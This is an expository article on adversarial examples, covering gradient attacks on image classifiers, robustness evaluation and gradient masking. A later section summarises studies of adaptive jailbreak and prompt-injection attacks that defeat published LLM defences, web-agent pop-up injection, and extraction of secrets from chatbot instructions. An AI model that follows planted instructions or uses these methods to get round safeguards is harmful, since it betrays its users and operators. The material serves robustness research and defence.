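# Adversarial Examples as Tests of Robustness and as Training Data

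## What adversarial examples are

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong or forbidden output. In the standard case, the model is a classifier, which takes an input such as a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. An attacker starts with a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes the brightness of many pixels, by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a different label. Adversarial examples can also be text. A spammer who misspells a few words so that a message gets past a mail filter has made one, and so has a user who words a question so that a chatbot gives instructions its developer forbids.

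The term also covers images that the model still classifies correctly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, call every image their methods produce adversarial, though none of the methods guarantees an error.

### Threat models

Adversarial attacks need rules about what the attacker may do, because anyone can change a cat classifier's output by swapping the cat for a dog. Researchers set these rules in a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes to the input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim that a model is robust is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

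An attacker may want the model to give any wrong label, or one particular wrong label. For a malware detector, usually the only error that matters is labeling a malicious program as harmless. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access has the whole model, including its parameters, which are the numbers set by training. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times.

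The permitted changes form the perturbation set, usually written $S$. For images, $S$ is commonly defined by an $\ell_\infty$ ("ell-infinity") limit, which means no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount $\epsilon$. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and $\epsilon$ is 8, a pixel with value 100 can take any value from 92 to 108, and every pixel in the image may change at once. The limit is a stand-in for the requirement that the picture still show the same thing and the original label still be correct. Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real attackers poorly. They defend it because it is exact, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly also fail under more realistic rules. In malware detection, the change doesn't have to be small, because the attacker can rewrite as much of the program as they like, provided it still does its damage.

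### How researchers found them

The first adversarial examples against learned classifiers were spam messages. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get a message past a linear filter. Such a filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, so the attacker changes the words with the largest weights first.

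For some years it seemed plausible that nonlinear models would be more robust than linear ones. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the files. They interpreted this as robustness. Biggio and Roli attributed it to the attack, which was suited to linear classifiers and had not been adapted to the detector.

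Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) described a better attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. They followed the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest, and whenever a step went beyond the permitted distance, they moved the point back to that limit. They again tested mainly on PDF files. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking the file, so they allowed only additions. Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files and attacking that.

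Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) came to the same phenomenon from a different starting point and named it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They studied neural networks, which are models built from layers of simple units with adjustable weights. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what image networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change to an image that would change the label the network gave it. They expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

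Two further results made adversarial examples hard to dismiss as a quirk. First, random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. Noise about sixteen times as strong left handwritten digits hardly readable to people, yet accuracy on them was still 51%, compared with zero on the adversarial versions. Second, an adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different design or different training data, though the rate varies widely. Among the digit classifiers tested, between 2% and 87% of the examples made for one network caused an error in another, depending on the pair.

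### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that uses simple arithmetic. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and picks a class based on the sign of the total. Suppose a classifier labels an image "cat" if the total is positive and "not cat" if it is negative. It has 1,000 inputs, each weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and some image scores +1.5, so the classifier labels it "cat".

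The attacker may move each input by 0.02, which is about five steps on the 0-to-255 scale if the inputs run from 0 to 1. They lower every input with a positive weight and raise every input with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, so 1,000 changes lower it by 2, from +1.5 to −0.5, and the label flips.

Had the attacker picked the directions by coin toss, most of the moves would have cancelled. The typical shift would then be about 0.06 (0.002 times the square root of 1,000), nowhere near enough. That is why noise is such a poor substitute for an attack. In general, with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the worst-case shift is

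$$\epsilon \, m \, n ,$$

which grows with the number of inputs although no single input moves by more than $\epsilon$. With 100 inputs instead of 1,000, the same attack would shift the score by only 0.2.

The effect is easy to produce on real data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it had an error rate of 1.6%. Changing every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate to 99%. People can still read the altered digits because the originals are nearly pure black and white.

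It is less clear whether the linear account also explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, because designers build these networks to behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this premise by measuring how often a network switches from one linear piece to another along a straight line through the input space. The network switched more often in the adversarial direction than in random directions, and the original image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces. This counts against the linear account as a full explanation of deep networks. The arithmetic still holds for linear models, and the attack derived from it works on deep networks either way.

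### Two gradient attacks

This attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the model's parameters. $J$ is the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $x$ to raise it. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function reduces each rate to +1 or −1. Multiplying by $\epsilon$ and adding the result to $x$ moves every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss. For the linear classifier above, the formula gives the same moves of 0.02.

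FGSM requires a single gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it caused a deep network trained on handwritten digits to misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.

Its weakness is that the gradient at $x$ describes the loss only close to $x$. After a full step of size $\epsilon$ the best direction may have changed. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this attack with a random starting point under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. It runs as follows:

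1. Choose a random starting point $x^0$ within the permitted distance of $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point $x^t$.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
4. Project the result back into the perturbation set: reset any pixel that has gone too far to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times, then give the final point to the model.

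Steps 2 to 4 make up one formula, in which $\Pi$ stands for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$, the pixel from the earlier example starts at 100 and reaches 108 after four steps if the gradient keeps pointing upward. A fifth step would bring it to 110, so the projection clips it back to 108. For pixels under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, projection consists of this clipping and a check that values stay between 0 and 255.

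PGD may still miss the worst point in the set. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient methods would rarely do much better. The result does not rule out an isolated point with higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

### Accuracy and success rates

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set, so an input counts as wrong if even one of those changes causes an error. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained on unaltered handwritten digits had a clean accuracy of 99.2%, but its accuracy on images altered with FGSM was 6.4%.

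Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so researchers test only the changes an attack finds, and the result is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The same network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. These figures are from 2017 and no longer show what models can do, but they do show how much measured accuracy depends on the attack.

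Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the model fails under a stated budget of steps or tries. The rate depends on which inputs are counted. Of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the network above would classify 873 correctly before the 20-step attack and 458 after it, so it fails on 54% of all the images. Carlini and colleagues note that many researchers count only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. By that count, the attack succeeds on 415 of 873 images, or about 48%, assuming it corrects none of the model's original mistakes.

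### Language models

With chatbots and other language models, the attacker's input is text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose intentions the attacker works against. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get output that the model's developer forbids. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user by planting instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Jailbreaks usually involve content that could harm the public, while prompt injections can lead a model with access to someone's accounts to leak private data, delete files or send unauthorised emails.

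*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks, gives a formal definition. The attacker takes a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model would normally refuse and transforms it into a new prompt $P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}})$. A judge function then compares the model's response to $P_j$ with the original request and returns "true" if the response fulfils that request. The judge does not receive $P_j$, because $P_j$ may disguise the request too well for anyone to check the response against it.

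This definition does not limit $T$, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Position*. The correct label for a photograph depends on the photograph, so an attack on a classifier is only interesting if the picture stays much the same. Forbidden output is forbidden whatever the prompt, so the prompt does not need to stay close to an original, and researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. One awkward consequence is that a user who types out a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it will get harmful output without finding a weakness worth knowing about.

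There is also no single correct label to check the output against. Many different responses are acceptable, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Evaluators mostly use another language model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues list several ways this goes wrong. Many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the content is harmless. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge, and a defence that filters outputs with something similar to the judge can score almost perfectly without being very effective. Prompt injections are sometimes easier to score, because evaluators can check whether, for example, an email was sent. For both problems, evaluators usually report an attack success rate, which means little without the number of attempts allowed and the rule for deciding what counts as success.

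### Generative adversarial networks

A generative model learns a probability distribution from examples. It can then produce new samples from that distribution, such as images that resemble its training images without copying them.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), a family of generative models, have a confusingly similar name. A GAN consists of two networks trained together. The generator turns random numbers into a sample, and the discriminator receives either a real example or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to make that harder. Ideally, the generator's distribution comes to match that of the data, and the discriminator can do no better than output a probability of one half. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, explains that "adversarial" refers to the game theory behind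 this set-up, and adds that one could equally regard the discriminator as a teacher.

Adversarial training, by contrast, means training a model on attacks against its current version, paired with the correct outputs. It produces a more robust model, whereas a GAN produces a generator whose samples should look like ordinary data. Both procedures set a maximisation against a minimisation, which has probably added to the confusion between them. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues noted the confusion in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the paper that introduced GANs, and explained that adversarial examples are not a way of training a generative model. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still describes GANs as "generative models that generate adversarial examples", which a standard GAN does not do.

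### Testing and training

Researchers attack a finished model with adversarial examples and count its failures to measure how robust it is. They also train a model on the inputs used to attack it, paired with the correct outputs, to make it more robust. Szegedy and colleagues did both in their 2013 paper. They counted the errors that adversarial examples caused across different networks, and they mixed a constantly refreshed pool of such examples into another network's training data.

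## Measuring robustness by attacking a model

Researchers estimate ordinary accuracy by running a few hundred or a few thousand test images through a model and averaging the results. Robustness is harder to measure because the score for each image depends on the worst permitted change to it, which researchers must first find.

### Robustness as a worst case

Carlini and colleagues give two common formulas for robustness. One fixes how far the attacker may go and measures the damage:

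$$\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\Big[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image with correct label $y$, drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{X}$. The model is $f$, the loss is $L$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance between the original image and the altered one. The formula finds the highest loss that a permitted change can produce for each image, then averages these losses over images. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the result is the share of images that the model misclassifies under at least one permitted change, which is one minus the robust accuracy.

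The other formula measures how far the attacker has to go:

$$\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\Big[\min_{x'\in A_{x,y}} \mathcal{D}(x,x')\Big].$$

$A_{x,y}$ is the set of inputs that count as a success for the attacker, for instance those the model does not label $y$. The formula averages the distance from each image to the nearest input in its set. Some researchers report the median instead.

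Suppose the nearest adversarial examples for three images are 2, 6 and 13 brightness steps away, an average of 7. An attacker with a budget of 8 steps can fool the model on two of the three images, so robust accuracy at that budget is 33%. If all three distances were 7, the average would be the same, but the attacker could fool the model on every image. The average distance is more useful when the attacker has no limit, because the success rate is then always 100% and doesn't measure robustness.

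### Three reasons for testing

Carlini and colleagues list three reasons why someone might want these numbers, and each calls for a somewhat different test.

The most obvious reason to measure robustness is that somebody will attack the system. In that case, the threat model should describe a plausible attacker. For a spam filter, this may be a sender who cannot see the filter's parameters and can only send messages and learn which ones arrive.

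Other evaluators have no attacker in mind and want to know how a system behaves in the worst conditions it could meet by chance. Random trials are a poor way to find out, because a million of them have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials. If a determined search finds no failures, one is unlikely to occur by chance. For a self-driving car's vision system, the perturbation set should cover the variation the car may meet on the road. The searcher should have full access to the model, since the test doesn't need to imitate a real attacker's limited knowledge.

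Researchers also use robustness to compare machine perception with human perception. Models that match people on ordinary photographs can drop to random guessing under changes that people barely notice. For this comparison, the changes should not fool people, and ideally people would take the same test. Viewing time matters too, because some adversarial examples also seem to fool people who have little time to look.

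### Upper and lower bounds

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might break more images.

A lower bound requires a proof, usually called a certificate, that no permitted change to a given image alters its label. The proof is easy for a linear classifier. The cat classifier in the previous section had 1,000 inputs with weights of +0.1 or −0.1 and gave an image a score of +1.5. If the attacker may move each input by 0.01, the score can fall by at most 1, to +0.5, so the label cannot change. No certificate is possible for moves of 0.02, because the attack in that example flips the label.

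Deep networks have no such simple formula. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that exact verification was often computationally intractable even for modestly sized networks, and that practical methods mostly required a network designed with the proof in mind. A proof method can also fail to certify an image that is robust, for instance because its estimate of the worst case is too pessimistic, so the share of images it certifies is only a lower bound on the share that are robust.

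Suppose a test set has 10,000 images. The model still classifies 6,100 of them correctly after a weak attack and 5,200 after a strong one, and a verifier certifies 3,000. True robust accuracy on this test set then lies between 30% and 52%. The weak attack's 61% is also a valid upper bound, but the strong attack gives a tighter one. The 2,200 images in between are unresolved because nobody has found a change that makes the model misclassify them or proved that none exists. Better attacks and proofs can only narrow the range, by lowering the 52% and raising the 30% respectively.

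The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is sometimes very small. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that had been trained to be easy to certify. Its certified accuracy was 93.32%, and it classified 93.96% of the images correctly under attack. On photographs, certified accuracy at the time was well below what the best uncertified models seemed to achieve.

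Both bounds apply only to the test images and the stated perturbation set. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) counts the perturbation set as one of three compromises that make a model look more robust than it is. The set stands in for all the changes a person would overlook, but omits many of them, such as a slight rotation. Another is the imperfect search, which may miss the worst point.

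An attack can also miss an adversarial example because of the loss it maximises. Attacks cannot directly maximise the number of errors, because an error either happens or doesn't and so gives no gradient to follow. They maximise a substitute loss instead, and the input with the highest loss need not cause an error. Suppose a model with three classes gives the correct class a probability of 40% and the other two 30% each at one permitted input. At another, it gives the correct class 45% and one wrong class 50%. The usual loss is higher at the first input, where the probability of the correct class is lower, so the attack returns that input. The model still classifies it correctly, and the attack misses the adversarial example at the second input.

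### Combining attacks image by image

Different attacks tend to break different images. Suppose attack A breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten, and attack B breaks images 3 to 6. Each leaves six images standing, so the better attack on its own gives a robust accuracy of 60%. But a real attacker can try both, and between them they break six images, which leaves 40%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each image before averaging. If $c_a(x)$ is 1 when the model still classifies image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise, the figure to report is

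$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\,\min_{a}\,c_a(x),$$

which is never higher than the accuracy under the best single attack.

Croce and Hein built this rule into AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings. The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Two of them are versions of PGD that start with a step size of $2\epsilon$ and adjust it automatically. At set checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or progress has stalled, they halve the step size and continue from the best point so far.

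One version uses the usual loss. This has a weakness: when a network is extremely confident, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The other version uses a loss based on a ratio of scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

The $z_i$ are the network's class scores before it turns them into probabilities, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by ten makes a network look far more confident but changes neither its answers nor this ratio. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

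The other two attacks work differently. FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, and Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients at all. This variety matters, as the results for one defended CIFAR-10 classifier show:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| PGD version with the usual loss | 39.99% |
| PGD version with the ratio loss | 32.34% |
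| FAB | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four, image by image | 18.50% |

The model's designers had reported 52.4%. The FAB attack failed on every image, so an evaluator who used only FAB would have found the model perfectly robust.

On all but one of 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and on 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and runs it on 1,024 images per model.

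### Gradient masking

The most effective attack in the table did not use gradients, which is suspicious. An attacker who can use gradients has more information than one who can't, and should do at least as well. When they do worse, the reason is probably gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradient does not lead to them.

A simple way to mask a model's gradient is to round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, but occasionally makes the rounded value jump. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, which gives projected gradient descent (PGD) no direction to move in. But an attacker can still change pixels enough to cross a rounding threshold.

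Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this was. They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against white-box attackers, without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, which came in three forms, and each form had a remedy:

- Some defences included a step with no usable gradient, such as a filter that cleans the image. Because the cleaned image is close to the original, the attacker can run the filter as normal but pretend, when computing the gradient, that it does nothing.
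- Randomised defences gave a different gradient each time. The attacker averages over many random draws.
- Some defences passed the image through a long chain of computations, which made the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so as to avoid the chain.

These methods completely broke six of the seven defences, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% when each defence was used on its own. The seventh kept 55% accuracy. The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training. The stronger one, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with its designers' claims.

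Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masked gradients:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
3. Attacks with no limit on the change still fail on some inputs.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
5. A larger budget does not help the attacker.

Some flawed robustness evaluations are easy to spot. One paper reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by up to half of the full brightness range. Changes that large can turn any image into the same plain grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

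Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list of five signs might be incomplete, but other researchers came to treat the absence of the signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. In one test, the noise raised accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the same network without the noise.

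### Attacks designed for the defence

The remedy for masked gradients is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker studies how a defence works and designs the attack for it. Carlini and colleagues consider this the most important part of any evaluation. Researchers tuned existing attacks against earlier models, and there is no reason to expect the same settings to suit a new one.

An adaptive test assumes that the attacker knows the defence. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A defence may still have secrets, such as random numbers drawn afresh for every input, but the defender must be able to replace them easily if they leak, and an attacker must not be able to work them out by querying the system.

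By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included some adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences published at leading conferences and circumvented them all. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were usually simpler than those in the original papers.

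One defence combined several networks and trained them to disagree with one another. Its designers measured 48% accuracy against PGD with ten small steps. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%, running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. A different attack succeeded on the remaining images. The original attack had stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether more attacks succeed, which would have revealed the problem.

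Another defence kept only the largest signals in each layer of the network and set the others to zero, which made the output jump when the input changed slightly. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope from 20,000 slightly altered copies of each image and used it to attack the model, reducing accuracy from 50% to 0.16%.

Not every defence fell to zero accuracy. One that blends each input with other random images fell from 57% to 43.9%, losing almost all of its claimed gain over the 42.5% of an adversarially trained network without the blending.

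Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate this work, because for any attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust. AutoAttack had been run on four of the same thirteen defences. On two of them it succeeded only partly, while the hand-built attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to defences that try to detect and reject adversarial inputs.

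### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, argues that researchers working on language models had forgotten these lessons. They tested defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks and prompt injections, or ran standard attack programs with small budgets. The paper reports adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

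There were four kinds of attacker. Three were programs that repeatedly proposed some text, scored the result and kept what worked.

- The gradient attack estimates which word fragments to swap from the model's internal gradients. The team found it unreliable on text and used it on only one defence.
- The reinforcement-learning attack uses a language model to write attempts, and adjusts that model's parameters so that it writes more like its successful attempts.
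- The search attack keeps a pool of promising attempts and has a language model rewrite them, with the target's responses as feedback. It stops after 800 queries.
- The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence the team chose the attackers it thought most likely to succeed, so not every defence faced all four. Eight defences were tested with the search attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model with access to tools such as email reads material containing planted instructions. The benchmark comes with a fixed attack, which makes a direct comparison possible. The table gives attack success rates for seven of the eight on two models of the time:

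| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

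Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt so that the user's task stands out from the untrusted material. Four other defenses are separate detectors that look for attacks. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the model still takes the same actions, since those must have come from the planted text.

The GPT-5 Mini columns show the problem with a fixed test most clearly. The fixed attack never worked on this model, even without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. The adaptive figures suggest that some did help a little. Spotlighting, for example, lowered the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. The team expects that a larger budget would raise the rates on this model. PIGuard did best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%.

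Three of the twelve defences train the model on adversarial examples, which their designers generated with hand-written rules and optimisation programs. The designers hoped the model would also learn to resist new attacks, but it did not. Against MetaSecAlign, the eighth defence on AgentDojo, the fixed attack had a reported success rate of 2%, while the search attack reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack had a 100% success rate against both StruQ, another defence against prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks. The study compares this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed stock of attacks had failed in the same way.

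The two remaining defences did no better. RPO, which adds an optimised protective prompt against jailbreaks, failed 98% of the time against the reinforcement learning attack and 96% against the gradient attack. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret phrase to repeat and flags the input if the model doesn't repeat it, but the attack evaded this check every time.

As a group, people were better attackers than the search program. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, since up to 500 people worked on each scenario and the program had a single run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two.

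The twelve defences do not include systems that decide on their actions before reading any untrusted material. The team left these out because planted text cannot change an existing plan, so attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. However, such systems can only handle tasks that they can plan in advance.

### Adaptive tests in 2026

A later evaluation, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), extends these results to defences for web agents, which are models that click and type on websites for a user. The attacker shows the agent a harmless-looking pop-up whose button leads somewhere malicious. In the adaptive version, a language model redesigns the pop-up using feedback from the defence, with at most ten tries per page.

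The adaptive attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs on average, both for agents that see only screenshots and for agents that also read the page's code. The success rate changed most against SnapGuard, a detector that inspects screenshots. For agents that also read the code, it rose from 15.9% with fixed pop-ups to 80.6% with adaptive ones.

Adapting the attack made little difference against most of the other defences, because the fixed pop-ups already succeeded at least 87% of the time. Several of these defences had stopped nearly all the pop-ups in an older benchmark, where the pop-ups stated their malicious purpose openly. In this case, a new fixed test was enough to reveal the defences' weakness.

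Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested defences against a persistent attacker. They put three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and had another model try to extract them, with ten attempts per round. None of the defences had been fully broken after 25 rounds. Over more rounds, all five single defences that relied on a model to protect the secrets failed, the first in round 39 and the last in round 277. Typically, almost nothing leaked for a long time, and then a single reply revealed all three secrets.

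Only the configurations with an output filter leaked nothing, across 15,000 attempts. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the secret instructions. The scoring program also looked for the exact text of the secrets, so a reply that spelled a secret backwards would have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The experiment therefore shows that the filter stops verbatim leaks, but not how much an attacker could extract in a disguised form. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

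### When success rates can be compared

These studies all report attack success rates, but they do not all measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, are based on comparing rates that are not comparable.

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. An attacker who makes ten attempts has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes a hundred has a 63% chance. Two evaluators could therefore report 1% and 63% for the same system and both be right. Adaptive attackers learn from their failures, so their chances can rise even faster.

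The success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or targets. The human attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded in all 29 scenarios, but most of their individual submissions failed. The share of successful submissions can even wrongly suggest that a defence helps attackers. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% with Spotlighting. The more likely explanation is that different people submitted different numbers of attempts.

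Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues used three measures. For SnapGuard with screenshot-only agents and fixed pop-ups, the agent reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of cases, did something there in 0%, and completed the harmful action in 24.3%. The agent could complete the harmful action without doing anything on the page because some buttons started a malicious download without opening one.

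Automated graders add errors of their own, which grow with the number of attempts. If a grader mistakes 5% of harmless replies for harmful ones, a perfectly safe model gets an attack success rate of 5% with one attempt per target. The rate rises to 99.4% with a hundred attempts per target, because the grader will almost certainly make at least one mistake per target.

An attack program can also learn to exploit the grader. In the test of StruQ, the program had to make the model produce a particular phrase, and it raised its score by repeating a string many times, which did not reveal a real weakness. The team therefore checked all its reported attacks by hand. A rule-based check like the one Deep and colleagues used avoids inconsistent judgements, but it detects only what its designers anticipated.

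Finally, a low attack success rate means little without a measure of ordinary performance, since a system that refuses every request would also have a low rate. One of the better defences in Zhang and colleagues' test checks each action against the user's task. With agents that read the page's code, it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs.

### How much effort to allow the attacker

A common objection to adaptive tests is that real attackers have limited time, computing power and knowledge of the defence. A defence that makes attacks ten times as expensive may be worth having, even if a well-funded laboratory can break it. *The Attacker Moves Second* partly accepts this, describing detectors as a useful but limited layer that blocks unsophisticated attacks.

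It argues for generous attack budgets because the test should show whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. Cryptography also relies on attacks needing a lot of computation, but the amount needed is beyond any existing technology. A defence that a rented cluster of computers can break in a day does not offer that kind of security.

The attacks often needed far fewer queries than they were allowed. When the search attack succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. On GPT-5 Mini, it was between 38 and 110. These figures exclude the scenarios in which the search failed, but they show that an ordinary attacker could have carried out many of the successful attacks.

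Information about how the defence worked also improved the search less than one might expect. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any such information and 95% of the time with full information.

Limiting the number of queries may not help much either, because an attacker can develop the attack on a different model. Zhang and colleagues took pop-ups that had worked on one agent and showed them unchanged to agents built on two other models. The pop-ups still succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time on average.

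The objection is stronger when an operator is deciding whether to deploy a particular system. An operator who can block a user after 500 attempts needs to know how the success rate grows with the number of attempts, which a single figure for an unlimited attacker does not show. In Deep and colleagues' experiment, the weakest of the single defences leaked all the secrets after about 390 attempts and the strongest after about 2,770. With a limit of 500, only the two weakest of the five would have failed, at least in that one run.

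## Training a model on adversarial examples

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its average loss on the training data. Adversarial training lowers the average loss that remains after an attacker has changed every input. Mądry and colleagues wrote this aim as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

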